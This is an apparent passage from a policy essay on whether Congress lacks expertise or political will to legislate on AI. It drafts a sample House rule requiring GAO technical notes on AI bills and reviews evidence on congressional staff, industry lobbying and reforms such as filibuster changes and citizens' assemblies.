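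The summary also includes specific terms for the people involved. CAISI could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. If a company punished an employee for reporting a violation, the employee could get the job back with double back pay. Auditors would be immune from claims over harm from a model they had audited. A general call for "independent testing" leaves out that kind of detail, which would matter a great deal to injured people.

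Federal drafters also had state laws to work from. The draft's $500 million threshold and incident-reporting deadlines match those in California's SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws on the same models. An office that wants an incident-reporting bill could copy most of the text from existing ones in an afternoon.

In September, Trahan said "We have legislative proposals ready" and that Congress lacked "willpower". She has an interest in saying so because she wrote one of the proposals, but the record mostly supports her on audits, reporting and whistleblowers. It is wrong to say that calls to govern AI lack legislative text on those subjects.

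The explanation that the text can't be written yet holds up better for what Jeffries asked for. The June draft doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, and the AI Kill Switch Act is about stopping a dangerous system, not slowing an industry. When more than a thousand insiders ask for someone to develop the tools for slowing down, they more or less concede that no one could draft a complete bill yet.

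Only some proposals to strengthen Congress itself have been written as bills. Takano has a bill for a technology office, but most proposals for special committees have no bill number. The June draft would have GAO write three more reports, on obstacles to AI innovation, the security of models and data centres, and liquid cooling. The draft's summary mentions no new money for GAO.

### When a broad call is useful

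A demand can put a subject on the agenda even without a bill. In *Legislative imagination must match the significance of AI*, Frazier gives the example of Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California. In 1933 Townsend wrote to a local newspaper proposing that the government pay every older person $200 a month, about $4,800 today, provided they spent it before the next payment. The letter started one of the largest citizen movements the country had seen. The plan failed, but Frazier thinks the Social Security Act of 1935 might not have passed without it.

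There is some evidence for this. Frances Perkins, then labor secretary, recalled President Roosevelt telling her that Congress could not withstand the pressure for Townsend's plan unless the administration had a solid one of its own. But Roosevelt set up the committee that designed Social Security in June 1934, when the Townsend movement was still young. The movement probably strengthened the case for a programme already under way.

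The Townsend example also gives less support to vague proposals than it seems to, because his plan was quite precise. It specified how much retired people over 60 would receive, on what condition, and that a 2% tax on transactions would fund the payments. This allowed economists to work out that the plan would cost about half the national income, the House to vote it down, and the officials who wrote the Social Security Act to design a better alternative to a specific rival. Frazier wants people to propose equally bold ideas for workers who lose out to AI. A proposal modeled on Townsend's would state details such as the monthly payment, but Frazier's essay leaves the details of his own ideas to other articles.

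A broad call seems defensible when the speaker is asking for something other than a law, such as time on the House floor, or when a subject is so new that any text would be a guess. Obernolte and Trahan took a middle course by presenting a full text as unfinished, and they got seven weeks of objections they could use. These reasons weaken with time. A member who has called for action for two years and still has no preferred bill may simply not want one, much as some members were happy to leave AI to a task force.

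### Turning one slogan into six clauses

Suppose a member tells a town hall that "Congress must be upgraded for AI". Nobody objects, because each listener can imagine the upgrade they prefer. One thinks of a technology office like the one in H.R. 10946, another of better pay for staff, another of a select committee. An aide drafting the bill has to pick one, which will disappoint the listeners who wanted something else.

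Suppose the aide picks a technical check on AI bills, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates. The check would be a required step in passing a bill, unlike the old Office of Technology Assessment's reports. The House could adopt everything except the funding by simple resolution.

> **Bills covered.** This rule applies when a standing committee considers a bill that would regulate the development, testing or release of general-purpose AI models.

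Members who worry most about discrimination would object because the rule wouldn't cover a bill on AI in hiring. If the aide widens the rule to "any bill concerning AI", a farm bill with one paragraph on crop-monitoring software would need a technical review, and committee chairs would strongly oppose that version.

> **Duty.** Before the committee votes to approve the bill, the Government Accountability Office shall publish a technical note. The note shall identify current models the bill would cover, assess whether anyone can perform the tests it requires, and describe how a company could avoid its requirements. The note shall not recommend a vote for or against the bill.

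People disagree about who can be trusted to write the notes. Supporters of a new technology office would want it to write them, and some Republicans would want neither the office nor the notes. Sponsors may also dislike paying an agency to publish a list of their bill's loopholes. But the companies' lawyers will find the loopholes anyway, and with the notes, members would at least know about them before the vote.

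> **Trigger.** The chair shall request the note at least 14 days before the vote. If GAO misses that deadline, the committee may proceed without it.

Two weeks is short for a serious analysis, but a longer deadline would give opponents of regulation a new way to delay every AI bill. Without the second sentence, an overworked GAO could block legislation by accident. Members who want fast rules and members who want careful ones will disagree about the deadline more than about anything else in the text.

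> **Enforcement.** Any member may object on the House floor to a bill whose chair did not request a note. The House shall not consider that bill unless a majority votes to waive the objection.

This penalty is mild because a majority can vote to waive the rule, and the House routinely waives its own rules when leaders want a bill to move. Requiring a two-thirds vote for a waiver would make the rule harder to bypass. It would also let the minority hold up a bill over a missed form, so few Speakers would agree to it.

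> **Money.** For technical notes on artificial intelligence bills, $2,000,000.

This line has to go into a spending bill, because a House resolution can't appropriate money. The figure is a rough estimate. If 11 AI bills clear committee in a summer, that suggests about 44 a year. If two analysts spend two weeks on each bill, GAO would need 176 weeks of work a year, or about four full-time people. At $250,000 each, they would cost $1 million. Bills bunch up before recesses, so the aide doubles the figure to $2 million. Appropriators may answer that GAO already has a technology team and should do the work within its existing budget, which would delay a study for some other committee.

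> **Dates.** This rule takes effect on 1 March 2027 and ends on 3 January 2029.

The end date changes little, because each new House adopts its own rules. Members who want the check to outlast the Democratic majority would need a statute, and senators would then have to decide whether to accept the same delay for their own AI bills.

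## Is the obstacle a lack of expertise or a lack of political will?

Reformers disagree about whether a lack of expertise or a lack of political will is holding Congress back. A technical note on every AI bill would help members who want to get the details right, but it would do little in a Congress whose leaders don't want to pass an AI law.

Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames a lack of expertise. He argues that closing the Office of Technology Assessment left lawmakers with few trustworthy sources of information besides the industry, and he wants Congress to "staff up". Kornberg and Kinsella of the Brennan Center for Justice make the argument more carefully. They accept that party divisions and the Senate filibuster make it hard for Congress to act, but think that shrinking access to nonpartisan experts makes both parties more stubborn. Members who lack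 neutral advice turn to sources that share their politics, and then can't agree on basic facts.

Kevin Kosar thinks Congress is weak by choice, since it could fund its support agencies more generously but doesn't. Transformer adds that voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* notes that an opponent could easily turn a vote for more congressional spending into an attack ad. If Kosar is right, the shortage of experts results from a lack of political will, and hiring a few dozen won't change how members vote.

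### Do bills that draw on research do better?

Kornberg and Kinsella cite a finding that bills with research language were 2.2 times more likely to get out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. Their text doesn't mention that the finding covers only bills on preventing drug and alcohol misuse. *How substance use prevention research gets used in United States federal policy* (2022) searched 1,866 such bills from 1989 to 2017 for words associated with research, then compared how far the bills got.

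The 2.2 figure is also an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference. If 10% of bills without research language left committee, the ratio would imply that about 19.5% of bills with it did, a little less than double.

It is much harder to say whether the research language helped. A skilled sponsor may cite studies and also be good at finding allies. A committee may add research language to a bill because it has already decided to advance it. Some of the bills used research only by funding more of it, which few members oppose. The language is also too common to be much evidence of an office's expertise. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* reports that the share of bills containing such language rose from 59% in 1993 to 70% in 2017.

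An experiment avoids most of these problems. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. They asked staff in one group what they needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers who could help. The other group received publicly available research materials. Over six months, about 23% more of the offices that met researchers introduced a child or family bill with research language, but these offices were no more likely to introduce a child or family bill at all.

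Access to experts can change what an office writes, but Crowley and colleagues did not test whether the bills were better or whether more of them passed. The offices that met researchers also valued research 7% more as a way to understand problems, but did not value it more as a direct basis for policy.

### What happens when experienced staff arrive

Able members may attract able staff, so we can't assume that an office is productive because of its staff. To separate the two effects, Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns*, tracked about 2,800 House aides who changed offices between 2016 and 2022. If the new office writes more bills after an aide arrives, and the aide's old office writes fewer, the aide probably made a difference.

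They found that staff account for at least 40% of the gap in bills written between high-output and low-output offices. When an aide changes offices, the effect starts in the new office that same quarter and disappears from the old one as soon as the aide leaves. The aide's productivity is unrelated to the new office's output before the move, which makes it less likely that good aides are just picking offices that are already improving.

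An office could still hire a strong aide just as it starts working harder on a subject, so Kao and Ji also looked at moves that were less voluntary, such as those of aides whose boss had lost an election. Staff's estimated share was even larger in this analysis, at 85.5%, but the estimate is very imprecise.

Personal staff mattered less once a bill was in committee. They accounted for only 20% to 25% of the gap in bills that left committee or passed the House, stages at which committee staff and party leaders have more influence. Their share rose to about 40% for bills that became law, but that figure is less certain because so few bills become law.

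More staff may not help if they are inexperienced. Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, compared House members with themselves over time, from 1997 to 2013. They scored members on the number of bills they sponsored, giving more weight to important bills and those that got further. The average score was 1. For a committee chair, about 7.5 more years of combined staff experience was associated with a score a full point higher, roughly the output of another average lawmaker. For a first-term member, five more years was associated with a score about 11% higher. For the average member, the gain associated with staff experience was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither the number of legislative staff nor spending on them made a clear difference.

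This matters for how the money in the December spending text is used. Kornberg and Kinsella want Congress to lift the limit of 18 permanent staff per House office, but Crosson and colleagues' results suggest that the same money would do more if spent on keeping experienced aides, especially those who work for chairs. The result for chairs may partly reflect their power, though, since influential new chairs can attract veteran staff more easily.

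Until 1995, the leaders of certain officially recognized House caucuses could use House money to employ shared staff. The new Republican majority ended the arrangement, and LegBranch reports that those leaders then became less effective compared with similar members of their own party. Because the leaders hadn't chosen to lose their staff, this is better evidence that staff make members more effective than a simple comparison of offices would be. But the leaders also lost office space and part of an organization, which may explain some of the decline.

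The evidence from the states is less direct. Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2020), in *Do Effective State Legislators Become Effective Lawmakers in Congress?*, used data on lawmaking in 46 states from 1989 to 2018. They found that highly effective legislators from more professional state legislatures (those with longer sessions, better pay and more staff) went on to outperform their counterparts in Congress. Those legislatures may have taught them to make law, or may have attracted ambitious people who would have done well anywhere.

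Even a professional legislature can lack time to use what its experts write. California's legislature is one of the best staffed in the country, yet *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* found that severe time pressure kept members and staff from using nonpartisan research on health. The paper suggests limiting how many bills each member may introduce, as 14 states do.

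All these studies of staff count bills or track their progress, so an office that introduced 20 badly drafted AI bills would look productive. Individual failures are better evidence of quality. Congress passed a law in 2009 to digitize medical records but did not address how hospitals would transfer them to each other, which slowed a $30 billion programme. In 2016, senators drafted a bill that would have effectively banned end-to-end encryption, according to Kornberg and Kinsella. A competent engineer could have spotted either problem quickly. But reformers picked these examples, and nobody has counted how often Congress ignored an engineer who did warn it.

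### What the money can show

Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent almost $50 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer. That total includes $16.5 million for Google, but *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) gives only $13.1 million for its parent company, Alphabet, perhaps because the two counted different filings. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts all AI lobbying that year at a record $130 million.

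Lobbying spending kept rising in 2026. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million between January and June. That is twice the annual funding sought by the coalition for a new technology office.

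The six companies that Fortune (2026) examined had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, or one for every 1.7 members of Congress, which Fortune rounds to one for every two. Moran gives a later ratio of one for every 1.5 members. By comparison, GAO's whole technology team had 157 people in 2023 to cover every technology.

Election spending is larger still. By spring 2026, technology companies and their leaders had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the midterms, according to Issue One's *New report details how Big Tech injects huge sums into its influence* (2026). That figure leaves out the autumn campaign and covers the whole technology industry, not just AI. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

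These totals show that companies think Washington's decisions matter a great deal to them, but not that the money changed a vote. Companies may lobby more because Congress is getting closer to acting, so heavy spending alongside stalled bills doesn't prove that lobbyists stalled them. Companies also want different things. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, partly on AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

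The industry can also lose, even when it lobbies heavily. In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which large technology companies strongly supported. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying* (Minkin, 2025) reports that eight of them spent $36 million on lobbying in those months. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, which Issue One credits to pressure from civil society groups and key lawmakers. But companies with permanent lobbyists can try again, and a narrower, three-year version of the ban appeared in the Great American AI Act a year later.

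### Parties, leaders and the filibuster

Better advice may not bring the parties together. The Journalist's Resource describes an analysis of 25 years of policy documents that found very little overlap between the scientific papers cited by Democratic and Republican congressional committees. Both parties cited more science over time, so both had access to research. The analysis can't show whether the parties started with different facts or looked for studies that supported positions they already held.

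Kao and Ji also estimated how much staff affect the politics of an office's bills. Members accounted for most of the difference between the parties, and their positions closely matched how their districts voted and how safe their seats were. Staff contributed little to that difference, though they pulled the more extreme offices towards the middle of their own party. On issues that don't divide people neatly into left and right, staff accounted for about 80% of the differences. AI may still be one of those issues, since members of both parties sponsor the main bills and members of both oppose overriding state laws. If so, expert staff could have more influence now than after the parties settle into fixed positions.

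None of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees in the summer of 2026 had reached the floor by mid-September. The committees had finished their work on the text, so the obstacle for these bills was the House leaders' decision about what to schedule. The filibuster can't explain the delay, since the House doesn't have one. In the Senate, Democrats have 56 seats and will need four Republican votes to end a filibuster of an AI bill.

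Congress can act when members agree. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate without a recorded objection. But it dealt with a harm that anyone could understand, and it imposed few requirements on the companies that build AI models.

### Reforms aimed at incentives

People who think Congress is weak by choice want to change members' incentives to act. Most of their proposals are about democracy in general and don't mention AI. The table gives a version of each proposal that Congress could enact, with illustrative figures and dates.

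| Element | Money and lobbying | Primary elections | Filibuster | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Statute | Statute | Senate precedent | House resolution and appropriation |
| Who is bound or created | Former members and senior aides, and super PACs | States | Senators | 150 adults chosen by lottery, and one House committee |
| Duty or power | No paid lobbying of Congress for five years; super PACs shall name their original donors | Shall hold one primary for all candidates, with the top four advancing | May end debate on an AI safety bill by majority vote | Assembly recommends; committee shall vote on each recommendation |
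| Trigger | Leaving Congress, or a gift over $10,000 | A congressional election | The bill reaches the Senate floor | The House refers a question |
| Enforcer | Justice Department and Federal Election Commission | Federal courts | Presiding officer, whom a majority can overrule | Any member, by objecting on the floor |
| Money | $20 million a year | Grants to states | None | $6 million |
| Start date | January 2028 | 2030 elections | When adopted | September 2027 |
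| Review or end date | Report after four years | Review after three elections | January 2029 | Ends with the committee's votes |

The best evidence for limits on lobbying concerns former aides. In a 2012 study, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge hadn't changed, so clients had evidently been paying for access. A five-year lobbying ban would reduce the value of that access more than the current limits of one or two years do. It might also discourage experts from working in Congress, since many aides accept low pay because they expect a better-paid job later.

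The main legal objection is the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has held since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress can't cap independent election spending, so a statute could make super PACs name their donors but not limit what they spend. A practical objection is that lobbyists supply much of the technical information congressional offices use, so restricting them without hiring its own experts could leave Congress knowing less.

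Supporters of open primaries think members would compromise more if they had to appeal to voters outside their party. Eric McGhee and Boris Shor tested this in California and Washington, where the top two candidates advance regardless of party. In 2017 they reported somewhat more moderate legislators in California but weaker evidence in Washington, and California had also changed its district boundaries and term limits around the same time. The main objection is that the effect looks too small to justify rewriting every state's election law. Open primaries would also come too late for any AI bill in the next Congress.

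Changing the filibuster would have a more certain effect. In 2017, a Senate majority ended the 60-vote requirement for Supreme Court nominees, and the next four justices were confirmed with fewer than 60 votes. Senators could create a similar exception for AI safety bills, although they would argue about which bills qualify. Opponents fear that each new majority would undo the previous majority's laws, leaving companies with rules that change every few years. A later majority could also use the exception to override state AI laws. The exception would not help much in 2027, because President Trump could veto a bill that passed with 56 votes.

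In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. They don't need donations or votes, so they can support measures that politicians fear. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. Public opinion had already been moving that way, so the assembly may mainly have given politicians the confidence to hold the vote.

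Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, finds that most assemblies have been European and about climate, that senior US officials under both Trump and Biden showed little interest, and that evaluation of such participation is still at an early stage. The strongest objection is that nobody elected the participants, and that the organizers can influence the result by choosing the experts and framing the question. An assembly might do well on a question such as how much risk from AI the public should accept, but it would be poorly suited to choosing a test for dangerous models. A committee that had to vote on its recommendations could still reject all of them.

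### Votes that would separate the two explanations

Control of both chambers will pass to the Democrats on 3 January 2027, while new technical staff would take months to arrive. House votes in the first half of the year will therefore be a fairly good test of what the obstacle was. If the House passes the FRONTIER Act with much the same text that sat unused in 2026, the obstacle was who controlled the schedule. If leaders offer floor time and the bill stalls because members keep finding that its definitions don't work, the obstacle was expertise. The bill could also stall over state preemption, which would suggest a real disagreement that more experts or more determined leaders could not easily resolve.

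The test is flawed because committee staff will change along with the majority, and the election may have changed some members' minds. If everyone expects a veto, House members can also vote for a bill to show their position without expecting it to become law. A bill that Democrats had negotiated with enough Republicans to pass the Senate would be stronger evidence that they wanted a law.

The House could test the value of experts. If 60 offices asked for an AI specialist and the House could afford only 30, it could choose the offices by lottery, as Crowley and colleagues did with their researchers. After two years, outside reviewers who didn't know which offices had specialists could check whether each AI bill covered the models it was meant to cover and whether anyone could carry out the tests it required. So few bills become law that a trial with 60 offices probably couldn't detect a difference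 in enactments, but it might detect one in drafting.

Congress's own budget is one test of Kosar's view. Earlier bills for a technology office died in committee in 2019 and 2022, when Democrats controlled the House. That supports his view, although the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for an office in 2019. From January, Democrats will write the spending bills in both chambers. Under the text released on 8 December, most government funding would run out on 19 March, so they could have to decide by then whether to include $20 million for the office.
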